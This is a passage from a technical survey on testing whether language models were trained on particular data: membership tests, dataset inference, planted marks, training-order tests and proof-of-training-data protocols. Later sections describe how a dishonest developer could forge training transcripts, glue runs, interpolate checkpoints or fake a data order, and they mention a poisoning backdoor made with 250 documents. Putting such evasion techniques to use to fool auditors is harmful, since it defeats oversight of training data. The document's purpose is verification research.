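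Membership tests have been more accurate on later training stages. Hallinan and colleagues found that plain loss reached AUCs of 0.77 to 0.92 on TÜLU, a set of models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Part of this accuracy may again come from the choice of non-members, which belonged to instruction datasets that TÜLU's developers had decided not to use. Membership may also be easier to detect because fine-tuning datasets are small and developers often repeat them. If a developer also releases the model from before fine-tuning, it makes an excellent reference model. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) uses it this way and concentrates on tokens that the fine-tuned model predicts wrongly. A pretrained model usually has no earlier version that differs only in the data under test.

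### Why the false positive rate is hard to measure

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, argue that the problem is deeper than weak methods. Someone who accuses a developer of using a document has to show that the test would rarely accuse a developer who hadn't. For a document *x*, the relevant false positive rate is

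FPR(*x*) = Pr(the test flags *x* | training did not include *x*)

where the probability is taken over repeated training runs. To measure it, the accuser would need to train many copies of the model on the same data without *x*. For a commercial model, the accuser doesn't know the data or the training method and couldn't afford the runs.

Researchers usually measure how often the test flags other documents instead. Zhang and colleagues use an extreme example to show that the two rates can be very different. Suppose half of all models trained without *x* happen to have a loss of 0 on *x*, while every other unseen document always has a loss of 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 would never flag the other unseen documents, but would wrongly flag *x* for half of those models.

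Documents written after the model's training do not make a fair comparison set because they differ in date from the training documents, as WikiMIA shows. Using only documents from just before and just after the cutoff date reduces this difference, but it limits the test to a narrow period, and the developer may have collected that source months before the cutoff. For example, a paper from February 2023 may be missing from the training data of a model with a February 2023 cutoff because the developer last copied the archive in 2022.

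The third option is to compare a published text with versions that the author never released, such as earlier drafts. These versions may differ in quality, and publication also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia but not on her books would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability, and a test based on the two versions would wrongly indicate that the developer had used the books.

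### How far the argument applies to open models

This argument is weaker for models with a published corpus and training code. Hayes and colleagues trained many models with and without each document, which Zhang and colleagues say an accuser can't do. The false positive rate of a small open model can therefore be measured, though this takes a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues also accept that a test on Pythia is valid when it uses the Pile's own training and test split. They add that the result applies only to the Pythia models and doesn't provide an error rate for a commercial one.

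Duan and colleagues suggest a safeguard that takes less work. Before trusting a comparison set, a researcher can measure how much its word sequences overlap with the training data and check that a held-out sample from the corpus overlaps to the same degree. This would have shown that the newer Wikipedia articles were a poor comparison set, since their average overlap was 13.9 per cent, compared with 39.3 per cent for the originals. The check can rule out a bad comparison set but can't establish that a set is fair, because a few words may still distinguish groups with the same overlap.

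Developers could solve much of the problem by holding out a random sample before training. Das and colleagues note that Dolma has no designated test set. If Ai2 had excluded one document in 10,000, chosen by a fixed rule based on each document's hash, outsiders would have about 437,000 fair non-members and could measure how often any score wrongly flags a typical Dolma document. That error rate would be an average for the corpus and might not apply to an unusual document. The held-out sample also would not strengthen the faint signal that Duan and colleagues found on the Pile.

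Zhang and colleagues do accept some kinds of evidence about commercial models, including a randomly chosen mark that the author plants in a text before publication. They also accept verbatim extraction, where a short prompt makes the model reproduce a long and distinctive passage that it would almost never produce by chance. Extraction is persuasive when it succeeds, but it works for few documents. Of the 713 documents in Hayes and colleagues' top 1,000 that had been trained on, even the easiest to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success. Extraction also doesn't identify the source, since the model may have learned the passage from a quotation or a copy on another website.

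### What a negative result means

A document that the test doesn't flag may still have been in the training data. With an AUC of 0.55 and a false positive rate of 5 per cent, the test misses 93 per cent of training documents, so a negative result lowers the chance that a document was trained on only from 50 to about 49 per cent. With an AUC of 0.70, roughly the best LiRA achieved on models trained in a typical way, a negative result lowers the chance to 46 per cent.

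A model may process a document once, early in training, and retain too little of it for a membership test to detect. A novelist who gets a negative result therefore can't conclude that the developer left the book out, and a developer can't use a negative result as evidence that training excluded a pirated or deleted text. A low score for a document on the declared list also doesn't show data subtraction, where a developer leaves out data it claims to have used. A checker has to combine the scores of many documents to find out whether a developer skipped a substantial part of a corpus.

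## Testing whole datasets, planted marks and training order

A score that is almost useless for one document can still be informative when a checker averages it over many. Suppose a score separates training documents from others with an AUC of only 0.55. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, their averages are 0.178 standard deviations apart. When the checker compares *n* documents from each group, the expected gap, measured in units of its own random error, is

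z = 0.178 × √(*n*/2)

With 100 documents in each group, z is about 1.3. If the model had not been trained on the data, a gap at least that large would occur about 10 per cent of the time. This probability is the p-value. With 1,000 documents in each group, z is about 4 and the p-value falls to about 1 in 30,000.

### Dataset inference step by step

Dataset inference applies this idea to a whole collection, such as one author's books. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, describe a version for language models with five steps:

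1. **Collect two sets.** The author supplies a suspect set, which the developer may have used, and a held-out set of similar text that the developer can't have had, such as unpublished drafts. The checker divides each set into parts A and B.
2. **Score the texts.** The checker runs every text through the model and computes 52 membership scores for it, including the loss, Min-K% and comparisons with reference models.
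3. **Weight the scores.** Using only part A, the checker labels suspect texts 0 and held-out texts 1, then fits a linear regression that predicts the label from the scores.
4. **Test the difference.** The checker applies those weights to part B, which gives each text one combined score, and uses a t-test to judge whether the suspect texts have a lower average than the held-out texts.
5. **Repeat.** The checker does this for ten random divisions into A and B and combines the ten p-values.

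The regression is necessary because no single score works for every kind of text. One score, based on replacing words with synonyms, worked well on philosophy papers but did worse than guessing on medical abstracts. Fitting the regression's weights on part A and testing on part B prevents accidental differences in the part A texts from inflating the result.

The ten divisions share texts, so their p-values aren't independent. Maini and colleagues combine them as

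p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀)

Ten p-values of 0.01 give a combined value of 0.096, so repeating the test doesn't make the evidence look stronger than it is.

The researchers tested the method on Pythia models, using training and validation texts from 20 parts of the Pile. For the 12-billion-parameter model, with 1,000 texts from each set, the p-value was below 0.1 for every part and often below 10⁻³⁰. About 100 texts were enough for more than half of the parts. When the researchers compared two halves of the validation set, which the model was not trained on, the p-value was always above 0.1. That check used only 500 texts in each group, so it was less likely to detect a small difference. The method worked better on larger models and on those trained on the Pile with duplicates left in.

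### How much text the method needs

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, adapted dataset inference to measure how accuracy changes with the amount of text. They tested single sentences, whole documents and collections of up to 500 documents. These are the AUCs for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model:

| Amount of text | arXiv papers | Wikipedia | Hacker News |
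|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 0.501 | 0.507 | 0.500 |
| One document | 0.697 | 0.560 | 0.513 |
| 500 documents | 0.943 | 0.844 | 0.709 |

The average document in the Pile has about 14,000 tokens, so a collection of 500 has about 7 million. Even with this much text, the AUC was close to chance for some sources, at 0.497 for GitHub code and 0.551 for court opinions. The Hacker News result varied widely between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.34.

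Puerto and colleagues found that adding text works only if the score for a single passage has an AUC of at least about 0.51. Small improvements above that matter a lot. A passage AUC of 0.51 led to collection AUCs between 0.5 and 0.65, while 0.53 led to AUCs between 0.6 and 0.9.

Their test was easier than a real dispute because they fitted the weights using 1,000 passages they knew the model had trained on, which an author accusing a commercial developer wouldn't have. They also had few non-members, only about 4,800 for arXiv, so they drew their 1,000 test collections from the same documents, with overlap. This makes the results less independent than results from 1,000 separate collections would be.

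As with single documents, later training is easier to detect. After the researchers further trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Wikipedia articles for four passes, 100 articles were enough for an AUC above 0.9. For a model fine-tuned to answer questions with written reasoning, 20 questions gave an AUC of 0.99.

### Why the held-out set is the weak point

A t-test can't distinguish a difference caused by training from any other difference between the two sets, and averaging over many texts makes both kinds easier to detect. If the held-out texts were slightly harder to predict for some unrelated reason, the AUC might be 0.52 even for a model trained on neither set. With 5,000 texts in each set, the test would then typically give a p-value of about 0.0002.

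Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, produced such an error with posts by a single blogger. They shuffled 1,400 posts, fine-tuned a small Pythia model on 450 of them and compared two groups of the remaining posts. With five passages from each post, dataset inference gave a p-value of 0.002, wrongly indicating that the model had trained on one of the groups. With ten or more, the p-value was below 0.001.

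The posts had been shuffled, so the two groups should not have differed systematically. Zhao and colleagues attribute the false positive to differences in topic between individual posts. The t-test makes this worse because it treats 25 passages from one post as 25 independent pieces of evidence, although they share a subject and vocabulary. A checker should therefore divide the data by document and count documents rather than passages. An author can also cause a false positive deliberately by supplying held-out text that is harder for the model to predict.

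Even a well-chosen held-out set has to stay private, because a developer who obtains it can train on it and remove the difference the test measures. Zhang and colleagues point out that unpublished drafts have a further problem, because publishing a text changes what other people write about it.

Zhao and colleagues propose replacing the held-out set with synthetic text. They cut the author's work into passages of at most 64 tokens and fine-tune another language model, Llama 3 8B, on some of them. They then give this model the beginning of each remaining passage and have it write an ending. They use the real endings as the suspect set and the generated endings as the held-out set. The two endings for each passage follow the same opening words, so they are similar in subject and position.

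Asking GPT-4 to paraphrase the text didn't work. A small classifier could separate the paraphrases from the originals with an AUC of 0.99, partly because GPT-4 overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover". For the generated endings, the AUC was only 0.522.

Since some difference remains, the method trains two classifiers to separate real endings from generated ones. One uses only the text, and the other also uses the tested model's membership scores. If the model had trained on the real endings, its scores should help the second classifier. The test measures whether the second classifier separates the pairs more clearly:

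average of [*c*₂(generated) − *c*₂(real)] > average of [*c*₁(generated) − *c*₁(real)]

where *c*₁ is the text classifier's output, *c*₂ is the combined classifier's, and an output near 1 means "generated".

For the blogger, this gave a p-value of 0.01 for posts used in training and 0.13 for the others. On 16 parts of the Pile, it gave at most 0.04 for training text and at least 0.06 for other text, so a threshold of 0.05 classified all 32 cases correctly. The paper describes all the p-values for other text as above 0.1, but its table lists four between 0.06 and 0.09. The threshold of 0.1 that Maini and colleagues used would have wrongly identified those four as training text.

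The method removes the need for private drafts but doesn't guarantee a false positive rate. A large model's scores may help identify generated text simply because the model is better at assessing prose than the small text classifier. Zhao and colleagues reduce this risk by allowing only positive weights on the scores. This helps because generated text is usually easier to predict than real text, while training on the real text would make the real text easier to predict. The method also can't separate an author's own text from quotations of it elsewhere in the training data.

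### Planted marks

With a planted mark, the checker does not need a comparison set that resembles the suspect text. Before publishing, the author picks one variant of the mark uniformly at random from a list and puts it in the text. If a model was not trained on the published text or any copy of its mark, the choice did not affect the model, so the published variant is equally likely to take any place when the checker ranks the variants by loss.

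If there are *k* unused variants, there are *k* + 1 places, and the chance of ranking first is

p = 1/(*k* + 1)

Suppose an author draws a three-digit code from 000 to 999, leaving *k* = 999 unused codes, and publishes an article that ends with "Reference code 482". After a developer releases a model, the author computes the loss on all 1,000 versions of that line. If 482 has the lowest loss, the p-value is 1/1,000, or 0.001. If it ranks seventh, the p-value is 0.007. If it ranks 412th, the p-value is 0.412 and the test provides no useful evidence.

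The variants don't have to be equally easy to predict. A model may assign "123" a much higher probability than other codes, whatever it was trained on, but the author had only a one in 1,000 chance of drawing it. The randomness comes from a draw the author controls, not from the model's training, which outsiders can't repeat.

Zhang and colleagues suggest putting a nine-digit identifier in each news article. There are a billion possible identifiers, too many to score, so a checker would estimate the real one's rank from a random sample. They also show how a publisher could hide a random string in a web page's code, where a crawler would collect it but readers wouldn't see it. Hiding the string makes other people less likely to copy it.

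The author should record the list of variants and the draw in advance, for example by timestamping a hash of them. Reporting only the successful marks would also mislead, because an author who plants 50 marks of this kind has about a 5 per cent chance that at least one ranks first in a model that trained on none of them.

A test can combine many weak marks in the same way as document scores. Suppose an author publishes 100 articles and tosses a coin to choose between two wordings of one sentence in each. If a model assigns a higher probability to the published wording in 65 articles, the p-value is about 0.002, even though no single article provides much evidence.

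### Watermarks, traps and deduplication

Some marks are spread across an author's whole collection. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) studies two kinds. One inserts a random sequence of characters into many documents, and the other replaces some letters with characters that look the same but have different Unicode codes, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a". Both marks are random, so the false detection rate is known.

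Wei and colleagues report that marks become harder to detect as the training dataset grows, but remain strong if the model grows too. They also tested the method on BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, using SHA hashes already in its training data as marks, since hashes look random. The researchers could reliably detect hashes that occurred at least 90 times.

Another kind of watermark changes which ordinary words a text uses. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and a program that writes or rewrites the text favours the green ones. A model trained on the text then tends to favour them too. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected this effect when as little as 5 per cent of the training text carried the watermark. That share is realistic for a small fine-tuning dataset, but no single author supplies 5 per cent of a corpus the size of Dolma.

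Meeus and colleagues proposed planting random text, which they called "copyright traps". Zhang and colleagues consider this a promising use of random marks, but point out that it doesn't establish a limit on false positives because it doesn't rank the published trap against unused alternatives. Adding that ranking would establish the limit.

Repeating a trap makes it detectable but also easy to remove. Dolma's filters delete repeated paragraphs, so a trap that appears as its own paragraph on 100 pages might remain on only one, far short of the 90 occurrences that Wei and colleagues needed for BLOOM. Putting the trap inside different paragraphs would get past that filter but not past one that deletes repeated strings. Using a different mark in each document avoids both filters, but the model then has only one chance to learn each mark. Developers can also remove hidden page text, unusual characters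 or strings that look like nonsense, often as part of ordinary cleaning.

### The order of a published dataset

The order of the items in a dataset can serve as a mark too. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses this order to detect whether a model has trained on a benchmark, a published set of test questions. If the dataset is exchangeable, meaning that every order of its items was equally likely before publication, a model that never trained on the published file should assign a higher probability to its order than to a random shuffle only by chance.

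The basic test computes the probability of the whole dataset in its published order and in *m* random orders. If *b* of the shuffles have a higher probability than the published order, then

p = (*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1)

This is the same calculation as for a planted mark. With 99 shuffles, the p-value can't fall below 0.01, and reaching 10⁻¹¹ would take about 100 billion shuffles.

Oren and colleagues therefore developed a second version, in which they cut the dataset into about 50 consecutive pieces and shuffle the items within each piece. For each piece, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from that of the published version, then use a t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero. The t-test can produce very small p-values because it depends on how large and consistent the differences are, not just on rank.

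To test the method, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20.2 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia, and added ten shuffled benchmarks of roughly 500 to 1,500 questions each. Six of the results were:

| Benchmark | Copies in the training data | p-value, whole-dataset shuffles | p-value, shuffles within pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1 | 0.099 | 0.156 |
| HellaSwag | 1 | 0.485 | 0.478 |
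| OpenbookQA | 1 | 0.544 | 0.462 |
| MNLI | 10 | 0.009 | 2.0 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| TruthfulQA | 10 | 0.009 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹³ |
| PIQA | 50 | 0.009 | about 10⁻³⁸ or less |

The test detected all seven benchmarks with ten or more copies and none of the three with only one copy. In another experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies.

The researchers then tested public models, including LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on a set of science questions. They warn that this result is only borderline evidence because they ran so many tests.

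The guarantee no longer holds if the published order isn't random. Questions in a file may be numbered, sorted or grouped by similarity, which can make the published order easier for any model to predict. Oren and colleagues excluded 14 of the files that make up the MMLU benchmark because the test flagged them for GPT-2 or BioMedLM, models that could not have trained on them. They recommend that dataset makers shuffle their data before publishing it and state that they did.

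*MEGAVERSE* (2023) used the test on 7-billion-parameter models and reported contamination by several multilingual benchmarks, including XQuAD. XQuAD asks several questions about each passage, so neighbouring questions share a subject. If the tested file kept those questions together, a model could assign the published order a higher probability without having trained on it.

### Traces of the training order

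Developers usually shuffle their training data, so the random order already marks each such run. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this order to test whether a model came from a particular training run. Like a palimpsest, a reused parchment that keeps traces of earlier writing, a language model retains traces of all its training text, but text from late in training tends to leave stronger ones. If the model came from the run, it should on average assign slightly higher likelihood to passages from later in the sequence.

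The test measures this with Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 if the likelihoods rise steadily with training position and close to 0 if the two are unrelated. Suppose a run used five passages in the order A, B, C, D, E, and the finished model ranks them B, A, C, E, D from least to most likely. With *d* as the difference between a passage's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8

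Of the 120 possible orders of five passages, eight give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so the p-value is 8/120, or about 0.07. Real correlations are much smaller, between 0.001 and 0.1, but a checker can sample far more passages. A correlation of 0.01 gives a p-value of about 0.0008 with 100,000 passages and about 10⁻²³ with a million.

The researchers also corrected the likelihoods with an independent reference model, as in single-document tests. This cut the amount of text needed to about a tenth. The best reference was a model trained on almost the same data in a different order. An unsuitable reference weakens the test but doesn't cause false positives, as long as the reference is independent of the order being tested.

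The test clearly separates the Pythia models trained on the standard Pile from those trained on the deduplicated version, which had a different order:

| Model | p-value for the standard Pile's order | p-value for the deduplicated Pile's order |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, standard | 9.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.15 |
| Pythia 12B, standard | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸⁴ | 0.95 |
| Pythia 1.4B, deduplicated | 0.96 | 5.4 × 10⁻²³ |
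| Pythia 12B, deduplicated | 0.93 | 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁵⁸ |

The two versions share most of their text, so it would be hard to separate them by testing content alone. According to the paper's main text, these tests used 100,000 tokens, but an appendix gives 100,000 passages of 64 tokens, or 6.4 million tokens. Only the appendix figure fits the results, because a p-value of 10⁻¹⁸⁴ from 100,000 tokens would require a correlation of about 0.6.

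Kuditipudi and colleagues designed the test for a developer who suspects that somebody else's product is based on her model, so they also tried it on 41 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six. Fine-tuning had made three of the Pythia exceptions far worse than the original model at predicting ordinary text. The test can also work through a service that returns only text, because a checker can estimate the likelihoods from the model's answers.

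Traces of training order persist through extensive further training. A test using 64 million tokens of queries detected the order of an OLMo 7B model's first pass through its data after the model had trained on another 544 billion tokens, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. For a later OLMo model that had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens, the test needed 256 million tokens of queries to reach a p-value below 10⁻⁴.

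A related test needs only text that somebody generated with the model. The checker retrains the last part of the run on several new shuffles of the same data, then compares how well the original and retrained models predict the text. Ai2 had already trained three versions of OLMo 2 7B on different shuffles of the same final 50 billion tokens. A test using these models and 640 tokens of generated text gave a median p-value of 0.0014, but results varied widely with only two models for comparison.

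### Why the data order has to be public

To run the order test, an outsider needs to know when the model processed each passage. The Pythia and OLMo models are suitable because their developers published data-order records as well as the text. The researchers had no order for the second pass of the OLMo 1.7 models, so they used the first. Its traces were fainter, so they sampled five million passages instead of one million. Passages from the start of a training instance gave the strongest results, so it helps to know how the training program split the documents. A developer who can't publish a whole corpus could still disclose the order of one part, such as its Wikipedia articles.

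The published order must be random within the training stage being tested. If a developer sorted the data by quality or date, even a model that had never trained on it could assign higher likelihood to later examples.

The training order must also predate the model, which matters more for checking a developer's claim than for catching someone else's copy. A dishonest developer could take any text, compute its likelihood under the finished weights, sort it from least to most likely and publish that as the training order. The order would then correlate almost perfectly with likelihood, and the p-value would be meaningless. A hash of the data order, timestamped before training, prevents this. Requiring the order to come from a standard shuffle with a short seed also helps, because a developer who tried a million seeds could expect a best p-value of about 10⁻⁶ by luck, which is far larger than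 10⁻¹⁸⁴.

### Inclusion without exclusivity

None of these tests can show that a developer used every declared document. Puerto and colleagues' method still classified collections of questions as training data when 20 per cent of the questions had not been used in fine-tuning. In the order test, if a tenth of the sampled passages had never been in the run, a correlation of 0.09 would fall to about 0.08, and with 100,000 passages the p-value would still be below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. To look for a missing part of the corpus, a checker has to test each source or stretch of training separately, with enough text from each.

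The tests are also poor evidence that a dataset was absent. Oren and colleagues conclude that the public models probably hadn't processed most of the benchmarks more than two to ten times, so the models could still have trained on a single copy. Their test can detect a file only in its published order, so it would miss one whose questions a developer had shuffled or reworded. They also note that someone could hide an encrypted copy of a dataset in a model's weights, where it would be nearly impossible to find even with full access to them.

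A planted mark can occasionally provide evidence of undeclared training data. If an author's mark ranks first among 1,000 variants but doesn't appear in the declared corpus, that suggests the developer also trained on something else. This works only for text that somebody marked before the developer collected it. For unmarked text, the checker still has to know what to test for.

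## Checking a training transcript against the claimed data

A training transcript contains the training data in order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints from the run. If a developer shares one, a checker can examine the run segment by segment, which allows much stronger checks than searching the final weights for faint traces of the data. Researchers call the developer the prover and the checker the verifier.

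### What a proof of training data has to achieve

Choi and colleagues define a proof of training data as a procedure that meets two conditions:

Pr(verifier accepts a true transcript) ≥ 1 − δ₁

Pr(verifier rejects a transcript that names a false dataset) ≥ 1 − δ₂

Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be well below one half. The second condition has to hold against any prover with a feasible amount of computing power. To meet it, the procedure needs two properties:

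- **Uniqueness.** The prover can't find a second dataset that, with honest training, would lead to the same final weights through a valid series of checkpoints.
- **Faithfulness.** If the prover supplies made-up checkpoints that training on the declared data couldn't have produced, the verifier can detect this.

Repeating the whole training run would be the most thorough check, but a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. Choi and colleagues therefore propose tests that require less computation, though they acknowledge that none is provably secure.

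### Proof of learning and the attacks on it

Proof of training data grew out of *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), a scheme for settling who owns a model. The real owner has a transcript of the training, which a thief lacks. The verifier reruns the training between selected checkpoints and compares the results with the transcript. A fake transcript counts as a successful forgery only if it takes less computation than honest training, since a thief who has to use that much gains little by stealing. A developer who wants to hide having trained on a pirated collection may be willing to use more, so a proof of training data needs a stricter standard.

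*Proof-of-Learning* considered four kinds of spoof: recreating the owner's transcript, producing a different valid one, producing an invalid one that passes verification, and producing a valid one for a slightly modified copy of the model. Within months, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) described how to produce a different valid transcript with fewer training steps than the owner's. The attacker invents a short series of checkpoints that ends at the stolen weights. For each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, the attacker slightly adjusts training examples until a training step on them leads from the first checkpoint to the second. The verifier's replay succeeds because training on the adjusted examples produces the recorded updates.

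*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) reviews a variant that takes less compute, in which the attacker trains honestly for a few steps and uses crafted examples only in the last step, which moves the weights all the way to the stolen ones. An attacker can also start from weights that are already close to the stolen ones and claim they were chosen at random. Statistical checks on the initial weights are too loose to rule this out.

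*Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that nobody had fixed the weakness in replay-based ownership schemes, and it breaks a newer scheme that checks only statistics of the checkpoints. It proposes that the verifier generate artificial data that would reproduce the checkpoints, train new models on it, and award ownership to the claimant whose data gives the most accurate models. This method may help a court choose between two claimants, but it can't confirm which documents a developer used, because the verifier never examines the real data.

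### A seed computed from the dataset

Choi and colleagues respond to these attacks by restricting which training runs count as valid. The prover must compute the random seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the documents, H is a cryptographic hash function, ‖ joins values end to end, and r is a 32-bit number that the prover chooses to allow several experiments on the same data. Two public random generators turn s into the initial weights and the order of the documents. The prover holds out the last documents in that order as a validation set, which is a fair sample of text that the model did not train on.

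This makes crafted examples impractical. To craft a document that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, the prover has to know the weights at that point in the run. But changing even one bit of the document changes the seed, which changes the initial weights, the data order and every later checkpoint.

The prover can still try many seeds to look for initial weights that lead to a particular result. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this would take too many attempts for a large neural network. Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, so a layer of 1,000 units has 1,000! equivalent arrangements. Different starting points should therefore lead to many widely separated sets of final weights. The argument fails for simple linear models, which reach nearly the same final weights from any starting point, and it relies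 on an unproven assumption that the arrangements remain far apart after training. The researchers considered the seed a sufficient defence, so they didn't test the crafted-data and initialisation attacks.

A prover can choose an ordinary seed, such as the 2662 that Ai2 used for two OLMo 2 runs, without reference to the data, so the seed gives no such assurance. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) puts the prover's identity into the seed, which helps against theft but doesn't by itself tie the run to a dataset.

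### Memorisation after each segment

A segment is the stretch of training between two checkpoints. To check that a segment's declared data produced the next checkpoint, the verifier measures how much better the model predicts a document than it predicts the validation set:

memorisation(d, W) = average validation loss − loss on d

The verifier then computes how much this score rises over segment i:

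jump(d, i) = memorisation(d, Wᵢ) − memorisation(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the validation loss falls from 3.20 to 3.18 over a training segment, while the loss on one document in that segment falls from 3.25 to 3.10. The document's memorisation score rises from −0.05 to 0.08, a jump of 0.13. A membership test on the final weights cannot easily separate memorised text from text that is easy to predict. Measuring the jump largely avoids this problem because it compares the same document before and after the segment.

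In experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia models, the average score for each segment's data peaked at the next checkpoint, most clearly in larger models. Near the end of training, the peaks were still visible in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, even in a sample of 0.1 per cent of the data. They had almost disappeared in the 70-million-parameter model, probably because the training program makes smaller updates late in a run.

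The verifier can also use these jumps to test the data order. The verifier takes a random sample of documents from all of training and finds their median jump over one segment. If the declared order is wrong, about half of the documents listed for that segment should have jumps above this median. If 560 out of 1,000 have jumps above it, the p-value is about 1 in 12,000. The test can confirm only that documents belong to the right segment, not their exact positions within it.

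### An upper limit on skipped data

The jumps can also show how much of a segment's data the prover might have skipped. The verifier finds the jump that marks the lowest 10 per cent of validation documents, then counts how many of the segment's declared documents fall below it. The estimate is

λ = share of declared documents below the mark / share of validation documents below the mark

If the prover skipped a fraction κ of the declared documents, those documents should behave like validation text. The share of declared documents below the mark is then

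(1 − κ) × (share among documents used in training) + κ × (share among validation documents)

The first term can't be negative, so λ must be at least κ. If 1 per cent of the declared documents fall below the mark, λ is 0.1, and the prover skipped at most about 10 per cent. If 6 per cent do, the limit rises to 60 per cent. A high value gives the verifier a reason to replay the segment, but it doesn't prove that the prover skipped anything, because some documents may have had little effect on the weights.

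The limit was close to zero for honest training with GPT-2 and with the Pythia models of 410 million and one billion parameters. For the one-billion-parameter model, it was only about 0.05 even when checkpoints were 5,000 steps apart. For the 70-million-parameter model, the limit was too loose to be useful.

### Replaying a segment

In segment replay, the verifier starts from checkpoint Wᵢ₋₁, trains on the declared batches and gets new weights W′ᵢ. The error is the distance between these and the reported checkpoint, divided by how far the weights moved during the segment:

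error = |W′ᵢ − Wᵢ| / ((|W′ᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁| + |Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁|)/2)

For a model with two weights, suppose the earlier checkpoint is (0, 0), the reported one is (3, 4) and the replay gives (3.1, 4). The replay misses the reported checkpoint by 0.1. Dividing this by the distance the weights moved, about 5, gives an error of about 0.02. The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below a tolerance ε in nearly all repeated replays. If ε is low, the verifier will reject some honest provers because of rounding differences, but a dishonest prover can hide changes if it is high. The verifier can choose ε by replaying the same honest segment several times and measuring how much the results vary.

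In the full protocol, the verifier first confirms the seed, the initial weights and the final weights. The verifier then runs the low-compute tests on every segment, looking for the wrong data order, a high upper bound on how much data could have been skipped, a sudden change in validation loss or an unusually large movement of the weights. Finally, the verifier replays any suspicious segments, plus some chosen at random.

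The memorisation tests require four sets of loss calculations: the segment's documents at both checkpoints, and random training documents and validation documents at the second. With 1 per cent samples, and assuming that computing a loss takes a third as much compute as training, the tests use 4 × 1% / 3, or about 1.3 per cent, of the original training compute. Replaying a segment adds another 5.6 per cent each time if the run has 18 segments of equal length.

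### The simulated attacks

For their main experiments, Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They trained it for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. The run covered 8.8 billion tokens, slightly less than one pass through the data.

| Attack | Simulation | Evidence of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing two runs together | The transcript switches to a second run after the ninth checkpoint | The weights move abruptly, and the later checkpoints show no memorisation of earlier segments |
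| Interpolation | Real training stops at the fifth checkpoint, and the rest are blends of that checkpoint and the final one | The blended checkpoints lack the usual memorisation peaks |
| Data addition | One segment has 50% extra text from OpenWebText, or 5% from GitHub | The weights move further than in other segments, and replay gives a larger error |
| Data subtraction | The prover skips 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared data | The limit on skipped data is higher than for honest training |

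Gluing lets a prover hide whatever data the second run used before the join. Interpolation is a version of this attack that uses blended checkpoints to replace the one large jump with several small ones. The researchers chose blends that kept the validation loss smooth, so checking the loss alone would not have detected the attack. A prover could also fine-tune each blended checkpoint on the declared data to create the missing memorisation, but this would probably move the weights suspiciously far.

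The memorisation tests can't detect data addition, so the verifier has to rely on replaying segments of the training. With the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, replay detected an addition of only one thirty-second of the segment's data. But the verifier has to choose which segments to replay, and unusual weight movements don't always show which ones were altered. If a prover replaces some declared documents with undeclared ones, the amount of training stays the same and the movement doesn't look unusual. If the prover adds text to every segment, all the movements increase and none stands out. The verifier therefore has to replay some segments at random even when nothing looks wrong.

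### How many segments to replay

The calculation is the same as for spot checks of documents. If 5 per cent of segments are altered, the chance that 60 random replays include at least one of them is about 1 − 0.95^60, or 95 per cent. If 1 per cent are altered, the chance falls to 45 per cent. The number of replays needed depends on the share of altered segments rather than the length of the run. If that share stays the same, more frequent checkpoints mean that each replay takes less compute, and no more replays are needed.

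One pass through Dolma would have about 640 segments of 1,000 batches each, so replaying 60 of them would take about 9 per cent of the training compute. If the prover altered one segment, the verifier would have about a 9 per cent chance of choosing it. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the verifier would have to replay 608 segments.

Checking the right segment may still not reveal poisoned data. Souly and colleagues created a backdoor with 250 poisoned documents containing about 420,000 tokens, roughly 0.01 per cent of one of these segments. The smallest addition that Choi and colleagues tested was about 3 per cent, some 300 times larger. They acknowledge that their protocol would also miss copyright violations involving only a little text.

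### What the protocol leaves out

A prover can also edit the weights directly, without extra data, and a small enough edit falls within the replay tolerance. It might instead train on undeclared data at a lower learning rate than the transcript reports, so that the weights move less. Choi and colleagues suggest this but don't test whether a prover could do it without harming the model.

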